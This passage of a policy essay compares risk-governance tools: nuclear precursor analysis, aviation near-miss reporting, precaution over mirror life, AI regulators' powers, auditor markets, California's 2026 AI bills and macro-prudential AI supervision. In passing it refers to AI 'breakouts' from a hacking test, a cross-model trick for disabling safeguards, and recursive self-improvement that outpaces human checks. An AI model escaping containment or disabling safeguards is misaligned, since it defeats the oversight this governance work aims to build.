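The accuracy of the program's estimates is hard to judge. The probabilities of the significant precursors on the NRC's list, which goes back more than fifty years, add up to about one, so the estimates imply about one core melt over that period. American commercial plants had one, at Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out. This is only a rough check, because one accident is too few to confirm the method and most of the total comes from two events in the 1970s, one of them a fire at Browns Ferry.

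The method would be hard to apply to AI because it relies on decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Nobody has comparable data for safeguards like those involved in the Hugging Face breach.

### How aviation gets people to report their mistakes

Pilots often know about a near miss before anyone else, and may have caused it themselves. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach near Washington and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*, an aviation safety newsletter. Six weeks later, a TWA crew misunderstood the same approach and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

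The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted reports, someone else had to receive them. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, so pilots had reason to be wary of reporting to it. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

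Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now have a practical reason to report. Under the rules in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
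- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes the names, returns the identifying strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original. NASA says that nobody's identity has ever leaked. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 8,800 a month in 2023.

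These reports help people discover hazards but are a poor way to measure them, because an increase may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more people are willing to report. Reports fell from about 108,000 in 2019 to 66,000 in 2020, mostly because far fewer planes were flying. NASA cannot fix the hazards itself, so it alerts the organizations that can and depends on them to respond.

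### Fifteen thousand close approaches

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then reviewed about 944,100 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. It found more than 15,200 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial plane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other, according to Axios' *NTSB "urgently" recommends permanent helicopter traffic restrictions near DCA* (2025).

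None of those operations had ended in a collision. By the 3 ÷ n rule, that record put the upper bound at about three collisions per million operations. The airport handled roughly 290,000 operations a year, so the true rate could have been as high as almost one collision a year. The close approaches, about one for every 62 operations, were a much better warning.

The FAA had the data but did not analyze it sufficiently or act in time, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). After an earlier near miss in which a plane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the FAA did neither and closed part of the route only after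 the crash.

### Precaution and its risks

Some dangers produce no near misses because nobody has built the technology that would cause them. Officials then have to decide whether theory alone justifies restricting it. Under the *precautionary principle*, they should take such dangers seriously, but the principle's weak and strong forms require very different responses.

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so regulators must forbid an activity that might cause serious harm until its promoters show that it is safe.

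Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the weak form of the precautionary principle is sensible but the strong form gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. For example, a country that bans nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal, which also kills people. Applied consistently, the strong form would forbid the reactors, the coal plants and the ban. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others.

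Sunstein still supports a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, officials should guard against the worst outcome but must consider the costs and dangers of doing so. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner takes a similar position in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He thinks it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when the probabilities are unknown, people care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.

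These conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection, since a precaution that could itself cause a disaster would not meet them. They also exclude many technologies. For example, a general ban on advanced AI would struggle to meet the condition about gains, because the possible benefits are very large.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth consistently uses one form of each of its main building blocks. A *mirror bacterium* would be built from the opposite forms. No such organism exists, and some scientists think the first is more than ten years away, according to *Mirror Life*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for American lawmakers.

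In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating one. They published a long technical report at the same time. Some of them had worked toward mirror life themselves before deciding against it. Their case has several steps:

1. Immune systems recognize and break down invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. They might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium, and this could be true of people, animals and plants alike.
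2. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria would have much the same difficulty, so a mirror bacterium might have few natural enemies.
3. It could not digest many natural nutrients, but some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. Other bacteria need little more than light and simple chemicals, and a mirror version of one of these might find enough to live on.
4. If it spread in the wild, nobody could recall it.

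The biology behind the first two steps is well established, although nobody has tested it on a whole mirror organism. The third step is less certain. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that a lack of predators might let mirror bacteria spread even where food is scarce, and that engineers could enable them to use more nutrients. Testing the complete argument in a laboratory would require creating the organism, which the scientists want to prevent.

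The group therefore called for a halt to work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, unless new evidence showed that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. The proposal fits Gardiner's conditions unusually well. Nobody can estimate the probability of disaster, and the worst outcome could be a global catastrophe. Stopping would sacrifice fairly few benefits, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living mirror cell. A halt would also disrupt little now, because the scientists do not believe that anyone is still trying to make mirror bacteria, and no industry has grown up around them.

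Some researchers disagreed. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that worries about mirror organisms should not stop research on mirror molecules. Drugs made from mirror molecules may last longer because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, and mirror bacteria could be a convenient way to produce the molecules in large amounts.

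The comparison with the transistor is a strong argument against banning a whole field, but a weaker one against banning a single organism that could reproduce out of control. It is harder to decide at what point research toward such an organism should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would help chemists make drugs but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. A ban that covered only the finished organism might come too late, while an earlier ban would mean losing more research.

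In 2019, before the warning about mirror cells, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities for work that aimed to build them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). After the warning, several institutions held meetings on the risks, including the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. The US National Academies held a workshop on the science and on how to govern the milestones on the way to mirror cells. Its *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion. The workshop was not an entirely independent check, because it was requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the scientists behind the warning also organize meetings.

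*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, from the policy research institute RAND, advises the United States to work with China and other scientific powers. RAND considers secrecy unworkable because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical.

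None of these meetings and proposals legally binds a laboratory. Restraint has so far depended on agreement among a few experts, which may be enough while the work remains difficult and expensive. Such agreement would be much less reliable if better tools let many more laboratories attempt the work.

### Scenario exercises and the evidence dilemma

In a scenario exercise, officials work through an invented crisis in the jobs they would hold in a real one. Organizers release news gradually, so officials have to make decisions before they know how the crisis will turn out. The exercise can show that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, or that a plan relies on the same nurses being in two places at once. It cannot show how likely the crisis is.

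*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends scenario planning for extreme outcomes, but this is less useful if officials imagine the wrong ones. In October 2016, the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a severe influenza pandemic, and concluded that its plans could not cope with the extreme demands. Officials had acted on only some of the lessons by the time COVID-19 arrived. The UK's public inquiry found in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza and on managing the effects of a disease more than on stopping its spread. Exercises covering several diseases would have been more useful than a better exercise on influenza alone.

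Policymakers also have to decide how much weight to give such exercises. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report called their position an *evidence dilemma*. Rules made early, on limited evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but policymakers who wait for better evidence may be too late to prevent the harm.

In the 2025 California report, Bommasani and colleagues propose accepting more kinds of evidence. They consider the science of testing AI too immature for a standard like the randomized trials that can often be required in medicine. They would include historical comparisons, modeling, simulations and *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They also recommend policies that produce evidence, such as requirements to publish safety practices, whistleblower protections and systems for reporting harmful events.

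This makes the dilemma less severe, because a government can require companies to disclose information before it knows enough to restrict them. If the danger turns out to be small, the requirement will have done little harm. But a simulation depends on its designers' assumptions, so critics can fairly question how well its results match reality. And disclosure helps only if it reveals the danger early enough for officials to respond before the harm occurs.

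### Whether foresight improves decisions

The best evidence that people can foresee events comes from short-range forecasts. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that brief training, teamwork and the selection of good forecasters all improved accuracy. Most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes in a way that forecasters of rare catastrophes cannot.

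In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the typical *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at about 0.4 percent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading one another, but barely changed their minds. At least one group was badly wrong, but there was no record that could show which.

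There is less evidence for scenario planning. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, 2013) found in an experiment with management students that it made their decisions less dependent on how a problem was worded. This is a benefit, but it does not show that scenario planning helps governments handle disasters better. Researchers can rarely test whether it does, because a prevented catastrophe looks the same as one that was never going to happen. For instance, the warning about mirror life clearly changed what some scientists chose to work on, but nobody can yet show that it prevented a disaster.

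Near-miss analysis has a stronger record because it leads to specific repairs, such as the new reactor lids after Davis-Besse. It failed at Davis-Besse before 2002 and over the Potomac more because of how officials handled the information they had than because information was missing. US law requires the Department of Transportation to respond to the NTSB's safety recommendations within 90 days and to give reasons if it refuses to adopt them. The working group that wanted to move the helicopter route had no similar right to a reply.

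## Powers and safeguards of a regulator that can adapt

The working group that wanted to move the helicopter route over the Potomac had good evidence but no authority to act on it. To turn new knowledge into a changed rule, a regulator needs at least six things:

- *A mandate that reaches unforeseen cases.* If a law lists the dangers a regulator may consider, officials have to pass over any danger that is missing from the list, however serious it looks.
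- *Power to demand information.* Without it, officials know only what companies choose to tell them. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, put the burden at one email every few months from each of about five companies. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.
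- *Delegated power*, which is authority from the legislature to change part of a rule without a new law. Without it, outdated figures stay in force. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.
- *Emergency powers.* A regulator without them can only ask a company to switch off a dangerous product while it starts the slow work of writing a rule.
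- *Expert staff.* Officials who cannot check a company's claims have to take its engineers' word for them. Winter and Bullock note that private pay for AI experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude.
- *Stable funding.* A regulator that depends on yearly budgets can lose its staff after one unpopular decision. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a proposed California ballot measure that would fund an AI commission from registration fees and annual charges on companies. That would protect it from budget cuts but make its income depend on the industry it regulates.

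### Fertility treatment in Britain

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed British fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991. Parliament wrote the most important rules into law, including a ban on growing human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The authority decides most other matters by granting or refusing licenses and attaching conditions. Doctors and embryo researchers may sit on the authority but may not chair it.

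The authority's mandate was wide enough to cover a case that legislators had not considered. In 2001 it agreed in principle that clinics could test embryos for tissue type, so that parents could have a baby whose cord blood might cure a sick sibling. A campaigner sued, but in 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the law gave the authority enough discretion to license the test.

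Mitochondrial donation was a larger step, and Parliament kept that decision. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers and which can cause fatal disease if it is faulty. Doctors can avoid this by moving the mother's main DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, but the change can pass to later generations. The law banned the treatment but allowed ministers to lift the ban with the approval of both houses. The authority convened scientists to review the evidence three times and consulted the public. In February 2015 the Commons voted in favor by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48.

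Even then, clinics needed approval to begin. The authority commissioned another scientific review, licensed one clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and has decided each patient's application separately. The Newcastle team reported the first eight births in July 2025.

This division of labor gave the treatment democratic approval and kept early mistakes small. It was also slow, and some women probably became too old for treatment while they waited. The pace was tolerable because each treatment affects one family and no clinic can operate without a license, but an AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release. The authority's powers have also become dated, and in 2023 it asked for a wider range of penalties and more freedom to update its rules.

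### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had most of the six things on the list when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. It was short of experts, so it relied on Boeing's. Congress lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. The FAA would have struggled to hire specialists in every part of an airliner, and airline safety had improved greatly over decades of such delegation.

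The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and it could act on a single sensor's reading. The FAA delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's staff, and important FAA officials did not know how far the software had changed. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

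The FAA's conduct between the two crashes is at least as troubling as its certification of the MAX. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the planes, but it warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them only after China, the European Union and others had done so.

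Congressional investigators later found a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of responding Boeing employees with delegated duties reported potential undue pressure. In 2020, Congress changed the law to require the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and to bar a manufacturer's managers from interfering with their work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that governments base AI regulation on agencies like the FAA, with compulsory testing and the power to block a release. A government that did this would face the same shortage of experts as the FAA, and the people who best understood an AI model would work for the company that built it.

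### Private verifiers with public licenses

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest a different source of experts. In their *regulatory markets*, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate at which models give usable help with a weapon. It then licenses private regulators, which design their own methods for reaching that outcome. Every developer has to hire one but can choose which. The government audits the private regulators and can revoke their licenses.

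Private regulators could pay competitive salaries and change their tests without waiting for a new rule. But as Winter and Bullock point out, the scheme still depends on a well-funded government office that can tell a good private regulator from a bad one.

California adopted a milder version in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood before a July hearing. A seven-member commission, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, would write two kinds of standard and review them at least once a year. The minimum standard would test whether an AI system complied with state law. The advanced standard would test whether the system went well beyond that, and auditors with proven expertise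 could qualify as *independent verification organizations* to apply it.

The July bill would not have made a company liable merely for failing to meet a standard. It also did not require developers to hire a verifier, whereas a regulatory market does. SB 813 therefore helps create a supply of verifiers, but other laws have to create the demand for them. The committee reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits of large developers, and that a draft federal bill would require checks by a licensed verifier twice a year.

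The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, banking, power grids and everything else that uses AI. The committee suggested having working groups draft individual standards, which is a sensible answer if the state funds the groups.

### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

Developers who can choose their verifier have a reason to choose an easy one. Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026), in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, discuss this "race to the bottom" as one of the main criticisms of the idea. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their packages of risky mortgages, and many of the packages received top ratings.

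The threat of losing a license deters leniency only if the government is likely enough to notice it. Suppose an easygoing reputation brings a verifier $3 million a year in extra fees, and losing its license would cost it $30 million. Leniency is profitable unless the government has more than a one-in-ten chance of catching it each year. For catastrophic risks, the government cannot reach that probability by waiting for accidents, because even a lenient verifier's clients will usually have clean records. It would have to repeat some of the tests itself.

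A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that better incentives can make auditors more honest. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the state regulator instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

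The American proposals contain parts of this system. The July version of SB 813 required the commission to write procedures for suspending auditors that take account of conflicts of interest and misleading reports. Anthropic's June framework, which the committee summarizes, would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and suggests government or pooled funding. AB 1 would have the state assign the evaluators who work inside large developers. Random assignment and central payment are probably the most valuable measures, because they remove the evaluators' reason to please the client. But they also remove much of the competition that was supposed to make a regulatory market innovative. An AI model's abilities are also harder to measure consistently than smoke.

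### The powers proposed in late 2026

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his administration recommended much stronger powers for the state. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the November report, according to the Governor of California. Two California bills, AB 1 and SB 27, followed in December. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law for the leading developers.

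| Proposal | Before a model is used | Stopping a model | Slowing AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November recommendations | State standards for all AI companies, with independent testing | Immediate shutdown in an emergency | State power to cap it |
| AB 1 | Developers assess catastrophic risk before internal use and release | Emergency orders to suspend training, use or release | No separate cap |
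| SB 27 | Monthly reports on how developers use their computing resources | Delays or limits on internal use of models that automate AI research | Limits on computing for frontier research |
| Amodei's outline | Compulsory risk assessments and outside testing | Government power to block risky training | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

The limits in the last column address *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors and people may no longer have time to check each one. A shutdown power does little against this unless officials know what is happening inside a company, so SB 27 requires monthly reports as well as limits.

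AB 1 would give its emergency power to the California Office of Emergency Services. The office could issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Newsweek reports that an order could also suspend a model's training, use or release. During the Hugging Face breach, such an order could have required OpenAI to stop its agents and tell other possible victims. But the state would have needed faster reporting to issue one in time.

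Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the November recommendations in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal law would be harder to pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that it would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation, and hopes this will produce a modest law.

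### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. People who want strict rules were also suspicious. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argued in September against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

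Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. That lead matters because a waiting period that applies equally to everyone keeps the leader ahead and takes away time in which its rivals might have caught up.

Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If outside testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, but then regulators may miss a dangerous model from one of them.

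The proposals may still be good. An airline that campaigns for strict maintenance rules may want to burden its competitors and also be right about maintenance. Parts of Amodei's outline would constrain Anthropic heavily, since a government could block its training runs and evaluators would work inside its offices. The charge is more useful when critics direct it at particular clauses and ask who would be exempt, who would choose the evaluators and who could later change the definitions. For example, legislators can adopt Amodei's idea of a waiting period and have someone else decide its length.

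### Building capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock would leave most of these restrictions until later. Under *radical optionality*, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend whatever it takes to become able to regulate well. They would require companies to report risks, protect whistleblowers, pay for testing, help companies guard their models against theft and hire more experts than they currently need. The word "radical" refers to the scale of the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving so large a transition would justify the money.

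Their case has four premises:

1. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. Governments will have to oversee it eventually, because it will have military uses.
4. Building the capacity to do so takes years.

The third premise is hard to dispute, since few people would leave a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons to the market. The second is weaker than it was when the essay appeared in April 2026, because the breakouts that summer made at least one danger concrete. A regulator does not need to predict the distant future to require stronger barriers around a test of hacking skills.

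The first and fourth premises support preparation, but they can undermine the case for delaying restrictions. If building capacity takes four years and the danger is ten years away, a government can prepare now and restrict later. If the danger is one year away, a government that takes this approach will have neither the capacity nor the restrictions when it needs them. Newsweek reports that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of both California bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. Even a modest chance that he is right is a reason to adopt some temporary limits while preparation continues.

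The strategy also assumes that governments will still be able to impose restrictions after waiting. Winter and Bullock cite the difficulty of undoing rules as a reason not to write them early. But an industry can also become harder to regulate as it grows, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Passing a law is also slow, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became federal law in 2023.

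They deliberately leave out new emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. They cite the American defense department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The worry is reasonable, but without such powers, a federal agency with excellent staff and complete information could conclude that a model was about to cause a disaster and have no legal means of stopping it.

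The spending argument is also too generous because experts are scarce and legislators have limited time, so a wasted measure can crowd out a useful one even if money is no obstacle. Someone who rejects the whole strategy would still have reason to adopt most of its measures. For example, an agency that intends to restrict AI next year needs reports, tests and staff even more urgently than one that intends to wait.

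### Borrowing from bank supervision

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to the many banks that had made the same bets and would fail together. Reforms after the crisis added *macro-prudential* supervision, in which supervisors look for dangers that build up across the whole system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the same kind of supervision for AI models that companies use internally.

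Under the proposal, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report their findings to a public coordinator, which would pass each one to a specialist group with a prepared response. Suppose a trick for disabling safeguards works on one company's model in March and another's in April. The coordinator could see that the weakness was common and warn the other companies, even though each affected company would see only an isolated fault.

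The other part adjusts safety requirements to the size of the risk, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. One measure, "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies three quantities:

compute-at-risk = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 operations that scored 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach would have a compute-at-risk of 10^25. A company would have to isolate a high-scoring model more strictly, release it more slowly or pay for more outside audits.

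A second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Suppose a company's own staff have an independence weight of 0.3 and an access weight of 1, because they have full access to the model. A thousand hours of their testing would count as 300. Fully independent testers who can only send the model questions have an access weight of 0.2, so their thousand hours would count as 200. The weights are illustrative, but they show why independent testers need proper access. A third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

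Requirements would tighten when AI capabilities advanced quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed. But the first formula measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading system, so if every company doubled both, every score would stay the same. This moving scale, which Mehta regards as an advantage, could hide the kind of industry-wide buildup that the system should detect. Mehta also watches benchmark trends and dangerous test results, which would catch some of what the formula missed.

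Companies would have a reason to manipulate the scores, as banks have done with their own estimates of risk. Newer bank rules limit this by not letting a bank count its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard formula. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits for AI to serve the same purpose.

Mehta acknowledges three limits to the comparison with banking. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way accountants audit a bank's balance sheet. Markets do not continuously reprice an AI company's danger as they do a bank's. And once a harmful AI system has spread, there is no rescue equivalent to a central bank lending money to stop a panic. The scores could give false reassurance if officials treated them as measurements too early. The reporting chain does not need precise measurement and seems worth trying first, though the federal agencies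 Mehta suggests for it have no power to require reports.

### How fast an American agency can move

American law makes rapid rulemaking difficult even for an agency with enough staff and good information. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. For a major rule, the wait is normally 60 days, and agencies often allow 60 days for comments. Those two periods add up to four months, and drafting the rule, analyzing its costs and replying to thousands of comments usually takes far longer.

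An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret this exception narrowly. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies stretch old powers to new problems. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested for it, because Congress had authorized the agency to regulate workplace dangers, not public health in general. In 2024 the court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

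A broad mandate like the British fertility authority's would be less secure in the United States. In 2005, British judges asked whether Parliament had left the matter to the authority's discretion, whereas American judges look for clear permission from Congress when a question has great economic or political importance. A federal AI law would therefore have to name unusual powers explicitly, such as an agency's power to suspend a training run or lower a computation threshold.

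California has its own Administrative Procedure Act. The Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 813 did not make clear whether the commission's standards had to go through the act's rulemaking process, and the committee suggested that they should. This would slow the standards down but would give companies a chance to find mistakes in them.

Agencies can save time by doing the slow work in advance. Winter and Bullock recommend *if-then commitments*, rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, like the steps in London's flood plan. An agency could propose such a rule, take comments and defend it in court years ahead, then apply it within days. This works only for emergencies that someone has imagined. For other emergencies, an agency needs the power to issue an order to a particular company, as AB 1 proposes, and safeguards against misusing that power.

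### Safeguards against capture and abuse

Judicial review is the most important protection against arbitrary action, but it can stop a regulator from doing its job. After the 2008 crisis, a council of American financial regulators gained the power to designate companies whose failure could threaten the whole system. In 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost the company. Because a court can take months to decide such a case, emergency orders should take effect at once, with a hearing within days, so that a company cannot continue a dangerous training run simply by suing.

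*Written reasons* are easy to produce, and the other safeguards depend on them. A judge can test an order only against the grounds the agency gave for it, and the public can use those grounds to check whether the agency treats similar companies alike. Written reasons are just as useful when a regulator decides not to act. If the FAA had been required to publish its reasons for leaving the 737 MAX in service, along with the estimate of 15 further accidents, the decision would have been much harder to defend.

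*Expiry dates* limit the damage from a mistaken order. Suppose suspending a model costs its developer $20 million a day. If the order lapses after 14 days unless the agency justifies a new one, a mistake would cost the developer at most $280 million. If the order stayed in force during a year-long lawsuit, it would cost $7.3 billion.

Mehta would also put expiry dates on the regulator's own powers, so that the legislature had to renew them periodically. This guards against a hostile government inheriting a reporting system that a well-meaning one built. But it also means a safety program can end through neglect. In July 2023 Congress let a federal program on the security of high-risk chemical plants lapse, and inspectors lost their authority to enforce its standards. Expiry dates are better suited to emergency orders than to a regulator's basic powers to inspect and collect information.

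*Cooling-off periods* stop officials from going straight to work for companies they have regulated, which reduces the temptation to please a future employer. They also make recruitment harder, because an AI expert who accepts a fraction of the industry salary may not also accept a two-year ban on returning to the industry. Winter and Bullock's proposed reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies would create conflicts of interest, because those experts would be advising the government about their own employers or competitors. Mehta's rule that company staff withdraw from cases involving their own laboratory would help with employers but not with competitors. Paying officials during the cooling-off period would cost more but would probably deter fewer good candidates.

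Cooling-off periods do not stop a government from misusing its own regulator. An intelligence service that read reports on dangerous capabilities would learn which models were good at hacking, and a president could threaten an unfriendly company with a shutdown. Mehta suggests legally limiting how officials may use the data, penalizing violations, and leaving model weights and users' data out of the reports. An oversight board with seats for companies and civil society would publish who had looked at the information. These limits are easier to write into a new system than to add later, when officials already depend on the data for other purposes.

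## Bodies that monitor financial, climate, health and national risks

A regulator with emergency powers depends on someone to notice the emergency. A *monitoring body* is an organization with a standing mandate to collect evidence on a risk and report on it. For a river that floods, the monitoring body is the office that reads the gauges every day and warns people when the water rises. The regulator is the agency that decides who may build on the banks. An advisory committee might be a group of engineers who advise the agency on a new levee, but only when asked. An accident investigator comes in after a levee breaks to find out why. Some organizations do several of these jobs. The NRC, for example, licenses reactors and also looks for accident precursors.

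Five questions help to compare monitoring bodies:

1. *What must it watch?* An office that reads only the gauges will miss a crack in the dam upstream.
2. *What data can it compel?* If the dam's owner can refuse to hand over inspection reports, the office has to guess.
3. *Who can silence it?* A mayor who worries about house prices may control its budget or its announcements.
4. *Who must respond to its warnings?* If nobody has to, a busy official can file the warning and forget it.
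5. *What is its record?* This covers the dangers it missed as well as the warnings it gave and what people did about them.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch the financial system as a whole. The treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators are members. Its legal purposes include identifying risks that arise outside finance and responding to emerging threats, as quoted in the council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). It can obtain data from its member agencies and from a Treasury research office that can subpoena financial companies.

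The council's strongest power is *designation*, which puts a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the treasury secretary, must approve a designation, so one political appointee can block it.

The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. None is still designated. GE Capital sold most of its business and the council released it in 2016, which was arguably a success. A judge overturned MetLife's designation the same year, finding, among other faults, that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal, and the council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. The council has not designated a company in over a decade,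 according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

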